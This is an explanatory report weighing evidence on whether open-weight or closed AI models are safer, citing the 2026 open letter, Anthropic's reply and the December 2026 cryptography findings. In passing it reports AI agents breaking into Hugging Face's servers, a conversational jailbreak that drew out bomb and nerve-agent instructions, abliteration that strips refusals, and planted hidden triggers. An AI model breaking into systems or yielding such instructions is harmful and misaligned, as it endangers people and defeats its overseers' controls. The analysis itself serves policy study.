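# Open-weight and closed AI models: what evidence would show which is safer

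## What is being compared: weights, secrecy and safety

Companies that train large AI models can publish them for anyone to download, or keep them on computers they control and sell access. The companies disagree about which practice is safer. On 24 July 2026 NVIDIA and 24 other companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter called openness a possible path to safety and warned against "assuming that closed systems are safer by default". Within days Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, replied that the opposite of the letter's safety claims seemed at least as likely, and that developers should settle such questions by testing models before release rather than assuming the answer.

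This disagreement is partly about facts that studies could establish and partly about what words mean. "Open" and "closed" can describe who has a copy of a model or who is allowed to know about it. "Safe" has at least four meanings, and safety can increase in one sense while decreasing in another.

### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts them repeatedly. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it without asking its developer. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the second *International AI Safety Report*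 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service such as a chatbot, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Each request passes through computers where the developer can filter it, record it, refuse it or ban the account that sent it. These measures are safeguards, a term that covers anything meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, including training a model to refuse certain requests. People who download an open-weight model get its trained refusals but not the developer's filters, monitoring or bans.

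Many companies and journalists call such releases "open-source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that in software and science, open source means that outsiders get the code, the data and the methods. Most AI developers who publish weights hold some of that back. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, and called the model the first open-source one of its size (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), but it kept the training data private. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay calls this kind of release "open distribution".

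Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behavior. A hospital might use it to make a model better at medical notes, or a university to improve a model's command of a minority language. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as part of their service, while holders of open weights can do it unmonitored on their own machines. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident, through small changes that standard tests don't detect. Deliberate removal is common enough to have its own name, "abliteration". Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search for "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

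Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A hosting site can take the file down, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military use although the licence forbade it.

Flaws in a model's weights are hard to repair whether the weights are open or closed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) found that quick methods such as fine-tuning remove flaws unreliably and sometimes only hide them, so a developer would have to train the model again from scratch to be certain they were gone. A closed developer can also put a new filter between the model and all its users at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope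 that people switch. The paper adds that people usually install software updates because an unpatched program endangers them, whereas someone who wants a model's help in attacking other people gains nothing from the update and has good reason to keep the old copy.

Closed weights can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can, and stolen models would on average be more capable than open-weight ones.

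### How much outsiders may know and examine

Who holds a model's weights is a separate question from how much outsiders may learn about the model and its developer, but people often confuse the two. Opacity means withholding information about a model, its tests or its failures. A developer can be opaque about a model whose weights are public, and fairly forthcoming about one that never leaves its servers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against this confusion. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) avoids it by calling a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

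*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, ranging from the sources of training data to the reporting of misuse. The mean score was about 41. The five companies with open flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, have far more influential models and averaged 30, slightly below the average of about 35 that the overall mean implies for the closed developers. Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses, finished in the top three. The scores are therefore poor support for the idea that a company that publishes weights will also disclose other information about its models. The index doesn't measure safety, since a company could disclose a great deal about an unsafe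 model.

External scrutiny, meaning examination by people the developer does not direct, requires access and permission to publish the findings, as well as disclosure. A developer can grant access without granting permission to publish. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol and was allowed to read its raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

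Four months later, Anthropic gave METR better terms. Six METR staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data. An outside evaluator with this kind of access is called an embedded assessor. OpenAI announced a programme under the same name in November, but researchers told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), that the access was much narrower.

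Since the two questions are separate, all four combinations of answers exist.

| | Outsiders can learn a good deal | Outsiders can learn little |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model: weights, training data and training code are all public | Kimi K3: weights are public, but the size, collection and labelling of the training data are undisclosed |
| **Closed weights** | Anthropic's Claude models: six METR staff work inside the company and can publish their own assessments | Midjourney's image models: 14 out of 100 on the transparency index, with nothing disclosed about training data, risks or countermeasures |

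The entry for Kimi K3 comes from NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own service and marks those items "Undisclosed". Zingg and colleagues classify Apertus as fully transparent, but outsiders still have to trust that its published weights came from its published data. To confirm this, someone would have to repeat the training, which few organisations could afford. Even then, the second run would produce different weights because training involves chance.

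The cells also differ in what outsiders can see. Anyone can probe Kimi K3 for as long as they like, but only Midjourney can do that with its own models. METR's staff at Anthropic can examine how the company judges risks and what it does after an incident, which no model download would show. The public then learns whatever METR is allowed and chooses to publish.

If a study finds that outside examiners catch serious flaws that developers missed, that is an argument against secrecy. It is also an argument for open weights only if the examiners needed the weights to find the flaws and the developer could not have given them the same access privately.

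### Four meanings of "safety"

Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. This definition is sensible for a single system but too coarse for comparing two ways of releasing models, because people on each side of the debate tend to have a particular kind of harm in mind.

One meaning of "safer" is less misuse, with fewer people succeeding in using models for fraud, break-ins or weapons. Another is fewer undetected flaws in the models, such as a tendency to deceive users or a hidden trigger that someone planted in the training data. These flaws can do damage even when nobody intends any. A third is faster repair, meaning less time between the discovery of a flaw and a correction reaching the copies people use. Repair can be slow even when many skilled people are finding flaws.

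The last meaning is a smaller chance of catastrophe, such as a pandemic started deliberately with a model's help. It needs separate treatment because simply counting harms works badly for it. A policy could reduce everyday harm every year and still be the worse choice if it made one such event noticeably more likely. There is also no track record, and Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far should not count as evidence of safety.

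Releasing a model's weights can help people find its flaws while also removing a barrier to misuse, as happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), published two weeks after the weights came out, independently examined the model's honesty, resistance to manipulation and knowledge of dangerous subjects. Agarwal tested the model through Moonshot's own service, where the company's filter was active, and also ran the official weights on another firm's servers without such a filter. He also switched off the model's reasoning in the unfiltered set-up, so any difference between the two cannot be attributed to the filter alone. The public weights let him examine the model without the company's filter, but they also let everyone else use it that way, including people with worse purposes.

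A third issue is whether a developer can fix a model after release. The security firm Mindgard used conversation to get past the restrictions on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, and obtained instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case. A prompt reply would have been better, but no correction would have reached the copies already downloaded.

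### Compared with what?

Every claim in this dispute involves a comparison, often unstated, with what would have happened without the release, restriction or safeguard in question (the counterfactual). If a fraudster uses a new model to write scam emails but would have written the same emails with last year's model, the new release did not cause the fraud.

Uplift is the measured gain in people's ability to do a task when they have a model, compared with people who don't. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a laboratory procedure with a model and an internet connection, and 100 others attempt it with the internet alone. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points.

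Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. A model adds almost none by reciting a recipe found in any university library, but it may add a lot if it can work out why a beginner's attempt failed. Uplift and marginal risk are easily confused because both are measured against a baseline, but the baselines may differ. A model can give large uplift over an internet search and still add no marginal risk if an equally able model is already free to download.

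Bengio and colleagues point out that judging each release by its marginal risk can overlook how small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise some risk by 5 per cent over the level before, each one looks tolerable, but the risk ends up 63 per cent higher than at the start.

Displacement is misuse that moves to another model when one developer blocks it. If a company bans 100 abusive users and 70 of them continue the abuse with a rival's model, the bans stopped only 30 people, even if the company reports 100 bans. Blocking also displaces legitimate work. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's investigators tried closed models, including Claude, but the safeguards flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it. According to CBS News, the investigators used open-weight models instead.

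A blocked user's scope for displacement depends on what else is available, and so on the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year on prominent tests. A person turned away by a closed service today would wait roughly that long for an open-weight model of the same ability.

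## The case that open weights make AI safer

In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), a group of companies tried to persuade the US government not to restrict open-weight models. They cited safety alongside lower costs, more competition and customers' control over their own data. Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

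### The letter and its signatories

Microsoft organised the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The first 25 signatories included the chipmaker NVIDIA, the model developers Meta and Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

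Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that NVIDIA profits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they mostly sell access to closed models. But signing did not oblige a company to publish weights or agree with every sentence. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), was more specific about Mozilla's reasons in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, singling out the letter's statement on safety as something Mozilla believes.

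In that passage, NVIDIA and the other signatories argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security. They write that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into or misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models makes this worse, they argue, by creating single points of failure, weakening competition and leaving critical technology with a few providers. Open weights, in their view, let a broad community examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the models over time.

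The letter contains no data, study or example to support these claims. The signatories argue by analogy with open-source software, which they believe has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They are fairly cautious about extending this to AI, writing that safety "may depend" on more people testing models. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was less cautious when he shared the letter, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

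Three days later, another signatory, the Linux Foundation, published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which cites estimates that 76 to 99 per cent of commercial software codebases contain open-source components. These estimates show that companies rely widely on open-source software, but they don't show that it is more secure.

### The risk the signatories concede

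The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of released weights and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities.

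This reply offers a benefit to weigh against the risk but doesn't reduce the risk, so open weights make people safer overall only if defenders gain more from them than attackers do. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signatories never make a claim that strong, but their conclusion depends on something close to it. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. The letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, so it could be right about that field and wrong about biology.

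Krikorian questions how much control a closed developer has. He argues that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, and most of the companies releasing the strongest ones are outside the US government's reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up this argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument is much more persuasive for a release that only matches existing open models than for one that outperforms them all. Krikorian also gives no evidence that people with harmful aims avoid closed services.

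*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, argues that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that well-resourced attackers account for most of the misuse risk. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. However, that report limits this view to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", whereas the framework is about the most capable ones.

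### A broader argument from the Columbia Convening

Mozilla and Columbia University have argued for openness since 2023, when more than 1,800 people signed their statement calling it "an antidote not a poison". In November 2024 they brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) sets out the results.

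They argue that safety depends at least as much on the system around a model, such as its filters and monitoring, as on the model itself. Krikorian makes the same point with the example of two developers who use the same model, one for a scam-call operation and the other for a nurses' advice line. If this is right, the people who deploy a model need to be able to inspect it, choose its safeguards and adapt them to their own users. A central developer cannot know what is appropriate in every hospital, school or language.

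François and colleagues conclude that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, safeguards that many organisations build for themselves, and oversight from different cultures. This conclusion rests on the participants' judgement rather than an experiment. By openness they also mean shared tools and public governance, which a company could support without releasing any weights. They mainly considered accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, and left aside highly capable attackers, so their conclusion has little bearing on catastrophic misuse.

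The letter and the longer arguments around it contain five claims about how open weights improve safety. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

### More people can study the models

Some safety research is impossible through a chatbot or an API, which returns little more than a model's output. To learn what happens inside a model, researchers have to record its internal activity and often change it to see the effect. They can do both if they have the weights, and other groups can then repeat the work on the same model and build on it.

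François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break down the internal activity of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models into parts people may be able to interpret. They also credit representation engineering, a method that works on a model's internal activity, with an 18 per cent improvement on a test of truthfulness. Text alone is not enough even for some standard statistics for judging a safety filter, which require the probabilities behind its decisions. François and colleagues found that commercial services such as Azure's did not provide these probabilities.

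Two papers that focus mainly on the risks, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), list safety research among the benefits of open weights.

More research makes AI safer only if it leads to better safeguards, so a count of papers is not enough to show that open weights help. If they do help through research, methods developed on open models would be expected to work on the most capable models too, and developers would be expected to adopt them. The case would be much weaker if the methods failed on those models, or if researchers with private access to closed weights could have done the same work.

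Cost also limits who can take part. Kimi K3's weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Running the largest models is too expensive for most would-be attackers, but also for many researchers. The letter's signatories ask the government to expand researchers' access to computing power, which would help.

### Outsiders find flaws and repair them

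After a release, people try the model in languages, jobs and situations that its developer never tested. Some find flaws and report them. The developer or someone else then makes a fix, and the people running the model install it. Users are safer only if all of these steps happen.

Tse and colleagues give good reasons to expect the early steps. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, and testers can attack it with the same public tools real attackers would use. But outsiders don't always need the weights. François and colleagues mention research showing that Google's Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity, rated German text as more toxic than it was.

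The later steps are harder, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can make downstream developers adopt a correction. Repairs also need funding. Krikorian, citing Mozilla's own research, says open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 per cent of the revenue. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says private companies have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for the leading open models. The tools available to volunteers had large gaps in 2025, when François and colleagues found that most filters worked mainly in English and that no open benchmark existed specifically for child safety.

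Supporters should therefore be able to point to serious flaws that developers missed and show that the corrections reached most copies in use. If many published flaws remained in those copies, that would weaken their case, because attackers can read about the flaws too.

### Defenders can run their own tools

A company responding to a cyberattack may need a model to read malicious code or reconstruct what the intruder did. A closed service may refuse because such requests look like an attack, and the company may not want to send confidential records to another firm. Running an open model on its own computers avoids both problems and lets the company respond sooner.

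Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) accepts as "a fair critique" that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but argues that guardrails create their own security problem when they stop people from finding and patching software vulnerabilities. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a group of companies developing open security tools, goes further and describes open models as essential for cybersecurity.

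Brookings, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation all rely on one example, the Hugging Face intrusion. It shows that the problem is real but not how common it is. If the claim is true, defenders with open models should contain intrusions faster than those with only closed ones, by enough to outweigh what attackers gain from the same models. The case for releasing the weights to everyone would be weaker if vetted defenders did equally well with less restricted access to closed models.

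### Many models avoid a single point of failure

When many organisations depend on one closed service, a single outage, break-in or faulty update can affect all of them. An organisation with its own copy of a model can keep working. It can also choose when to change versions, and François and colleagues value this protection against unexpected updates. Brookings adds that some machines, such as rescue drones, cannot tolerate delays or lost connections to a distant data centre.

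Governments can also interrupt a closed service. In June 2026 the US government switched off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Constantin argues that Anthropic then used much the same reasoning as the letter to defend itself. No government could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on the model, since it is valuable to be able to stop a dangerous one everywhere.

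Open weights remove dependence on a provider, but they don't guarantee a variety of models. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one can cause failures in many places at once. Companies that run their own copies of the same model still share its flaws. Removing dependence on a provider makes AI safer if organisations with open models keep working when a major provider fails, and if their own failures don't tend to coincide.

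### Closed developers' failures can stay hidden

When a closed model fails on its developer's servers, the developer holds the records and may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders learn of the failure only if the developer or someone affected discloses it. They can't take a copy of the model and try to reproduce the failure, so other companies may repeat the mistake.

Brookings overstates the case when it says the inner workings of closed models are "examined only by the people within the companies that developed them". METR had read the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two months before Brookings published this. Some failures of open-weight models also go unseen because developers cannot monitor private copies, as Tse and colleagues point out.

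Companies can disclose failures without releasing weights. In August 2026, the alliance that Nvidia launched proposed a reporting scheme for AI agents (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them. If such a scheme worked for closed models, hidden failures would no longer be much of a reason to open the weights. This argument for open weights would be stronger if auditors with access to closed developers' records kept finding serious undisclosed failures.

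| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More people can study the models | Methods that needed open weights improve safeguards on the most capable models | The methods fail on stronger models, or private access would have produced them too |
| Outsiders find flaws and repair them | Outsiders find serious flaws that developers missed, and most copies in use receive the corrections | Published flaws persist in most copies, or outsiders find as many without the weights |
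| Defenders can run their own tools | Defenders with open models contain attacks faster, by more than attackers gain | Vetted access to closed models works as well, or attackers gain more |
| Many models avoid a single point of failure | Users of open models keep working when a major provider fails | One flaw in a popular open model causes failures across many applications |
| Closed developers' failures can stay hidden | Auditors find serious failures that closed developers did not disclose | Closed developers' disclosures match their internal records, or more failures go unseen on private copies of open models |

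## The case that closed control makes AI safer

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter, Anthropic published a statement in which Dario Amodei explained where he disagreed with it. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He largely accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customers' control, but doubted its argument about defenders and its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

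Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. This has little to do with who can download a model, since the government could train its model in secret and never release it. Open weights matter to his second worry, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. He thinks open models may be riskier in these ways because their developers give up control over them. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

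He wants governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests might show that open models pose no extra risk, and he mentions new training methods that could make them safer. His case for closed control therefore applies only to models that turn out to be dangerous.

Axios reported that White House adviser David Sacks and others had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was ever his goal. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. NVIDIA's chip sales are likewise a reason to check the letter's argument carefully.

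### What control of the weights permits

OpenAI gave a fuller account of the benefits of control in a March 2024 comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). OpenAI (2024) recalled releasing its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019 and publishing the full weights after it saw no significant misuse. In 2020 it offered the stronger GPT-3 only through an API, because it could not predict what people would do with the model and wanted to be able to change their access if harmful uses appeared. It also wanted the revenue, which it said would help pay for research and safety work.

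The main argument for closed control is that developers can correct their mistakes after release. If they can act on dangers they discover later, they don't have to foresee every one in advance, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to get the decision to release right the first time.

A closed developer learns about misuse by monitoring how people use its models. OpenAI and Microsoft found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, then studied and disrupted their operations. OpenAI argues that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through the company. The hackers may have moved to another model anyway, and records of banned accounts might show whether they did, but OpenAI would still have learned how they worked.

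A closed developer can also add safeguards to a model already in use. Anthropic spent a year working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that blocks worrying conversations about nuclear technology, then added it to its Claude models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that anyone running an open-weight model can easily switch off a filter published with it, though such filters still help against accidents and unskilled misuse.

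The institute, a government body that studies AI risks, also says a developer gives up control over access to a model when it releases the model's weights. With that control, a developer can enforce its usage rules and decide who gets which abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected defenders early access to a model.

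But control only helps if the developer uses it. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI promised not to deploy "Critical" models, or even train them, unless it could bring their risk down to "Medium". It may have redefined the levels since, or decided that restricting access reduced the risk enough. Either way, OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept its promise.

Finally, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, or a government can require the developer to do so. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models without making this public. For open-weight models, the UK AI Security Institute suggests halting downloads and publishing a safer replacement as partial remedies.

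The institute's most promising method for protecting open models is to remove dangerous material from their training data. In tests with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Existing defences of that kind can fail within minutes, after fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. If the method also works on the strongest models, open models could keep some of the protection that closed developers offer, even after their weights are released. It looks less useful when the danger comes from a general ability such as mathematics, which a developer could hardly remove without ruining the model.

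OpenAI's comment also suggests limits to what closed control can achieve. In 2024 the company thought the loss of safeguards had little practical effect, because even its most capable models were not especially risky. It also expected the abilities of the leading models to spread widely eventually. On this view, closed control gives the rest of society time to prepare, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it.

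### The separate claim that secrecy protects

The argument for developers also hiding what they know is that some information is dangerous in itself. If a model finds a weakness in the encryption that protects bank transfers, a skilled attacker may need only a description of the weakness to exploit it, without access to the model. Publishing that description, like publishing weights, cannot be undone.

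Security researchers who find a flaw usually follow responsible disclosure. They tell the people who can fix it, give them time, and then publish. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI proposed something similar for dangerous AI abilities, in which developers would warn the operators of critical infrastructure before a wide release.

There is little reason to delay disclosing a weakness found by AI when it doesn't yet threaten anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The attack on HAWK cut the estimated effort of breaking its smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be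 broken*.

Anthropic was slower to release its next results, which concerned lattice cryptography, a leading approach to encryption that can withstand future quantum computers. It showed them to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. In the meantime, rumours spread that AI had broken internet encryption, but the main attack proved far too slow to threaten real systems. One critic, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, blamed Anthropic's secrecy for "unnecessary panic". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead blames the people who speculated before the papers came out. Both could be right, since even a short, well-meant silence can cause alarm once people know a company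 is hiding something.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said the move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, should speed up immediately. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption already in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said this discovery was different from the one Anthropic had published. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they didn't name the affected methods.

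The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The agency wanted such work limited to small teams that coordinated closely with it, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei writes that the private talks date back to the summer and that Google was also involved, though less so. By his account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. He could not determine whether every company paused.

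OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and moving most of their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. They did not announce a pause, and argued that continued testing would give defenders time.

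To support that last point, they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had written about the dispute a day earlier. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) supports responsible disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing down discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she too has a commercial interest in the subject.

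Her argument supports the companies against the NSA's request, but it also implies that if others will make the same discoveries, their own withholding of the details only delays attackers. Two rival companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests the delay could be short, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

Even a short delay could be valuable if organisations use it to replace vulnerable systems. It would also keep encrypted data that spies have already copied unreadable for longer, which new encryption cannot do. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, CBS News reported.

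Theft could undo all of this, and attackers would then know about a weakness whose details most defenders still lacked. Keeping the warning secret could also delay defenders. If the private talks began in the summer, organisations heard nothing official until December, though some could have started replacing their encryption months earlier. The government could perhaps have urged them to move sooner without explaining the attack, but rivals would have learned from an urgent warning that there was something to find.

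The episode also shows that secrecy about weaknesses can depend on keeping model weights closed. If OpenAI published the weights of a model that could find these weaknesses, other people could use it to find them again, and hiding the original findings would achieve little.

### Telling safety from other reasons for secrecy

A company may withhold information because it could help attackers, help competitors, or lead to lawsuits and investigations. The same document can raise all three concerns. Publishing OpenAI and Anthropic's methods for finding weaknesses would help both attackers and rival AI companies. Rivals might learn from the discovery dates how much effort such work takes. The dates would also show whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they say they did.

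Governments have mixed motives too. In 2024, about 40 researchers in a US government exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. Officials never published the results, reportedly to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it could benefit from a weakness others don't know about. Its public call to replace vulnerable encryption makes that motive less likely in this case.

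To judge whether a company is withholding information for safety, an outsider can first ask whether an attacker could use it. Safety is a good reason to withhold working attack code, but a poor reason to withhold the number of serious incidents the company had last year. The outsider can also ask who receives the information privately, since a company concerned about safety would tell the people who can repair a flaw, even if they work for a competitor. Anthropic planned to share its approach to nuclear filtering through an industry body, which a company guarding a trade secret would be unlikely to do.

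A company that keeps findings secret for safety should also publish them once the danger has passed. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date or condition for publishing their December findings. Anthropic's earlier choices are consistent with a safety motive, since it published attacks that threatened no system in use and withheld the ones that might. But all of these discoveries made its models look impressive. Publishing harmless information that embarrasses it would be stronger evidence of that motive.

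Public information cannot settle every case, so independent reviewers would sometimes need to see the withheld material. Eurasia Review proposes review groups that would state what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice papers did part of this job, and also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Even with full access, such a group may struggle to judge a finding. A program that breaks an encryption scheme in hours is easy to check, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), but a claim to have made an attack somewhat faster can take much more expert work to check.

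Companies could also make their claims about dates checkable. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the text. A company could publish a hash on the day of a discovery and later use it to prove what it knew then, without revealing the discovery in the meantime. It would have to add random data to the document before computing the hash, so that nobody could identify the text by testing guesses. When the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of one of Anthropic's lattice papers without adding random data, somebody worked out the title by the next morning, according to Mowshowitz.

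| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed control:** monitoring and bans reduce misuse | People who lose access do less harm afterwards | They continue with another model after little delay |
| **Closed control:** developers can repair safeguards after release | Fixes reach all users quickly, and the same attacks stop working | Slightly altered attacks still work, or known flaws stay open for months |
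| **Closed control:** limited access favours defenders | Defenders fix serious flaws before attackers get similar abilities | Attackers catch up first, or many defenders cannot get access |
| **Closed control:** developers can withdraw dangerous models | Developers withdraw them promptly, and the harmful use stops | Developers keep selling them, or users switch to stolen copies or equally able models |
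| **Opacity:** withholding dangerous findings protects people | Defenders replace vulnerable systems before anyone else finds or steals the details | Others soon find the same weakness, or defenders delay because they know too little |
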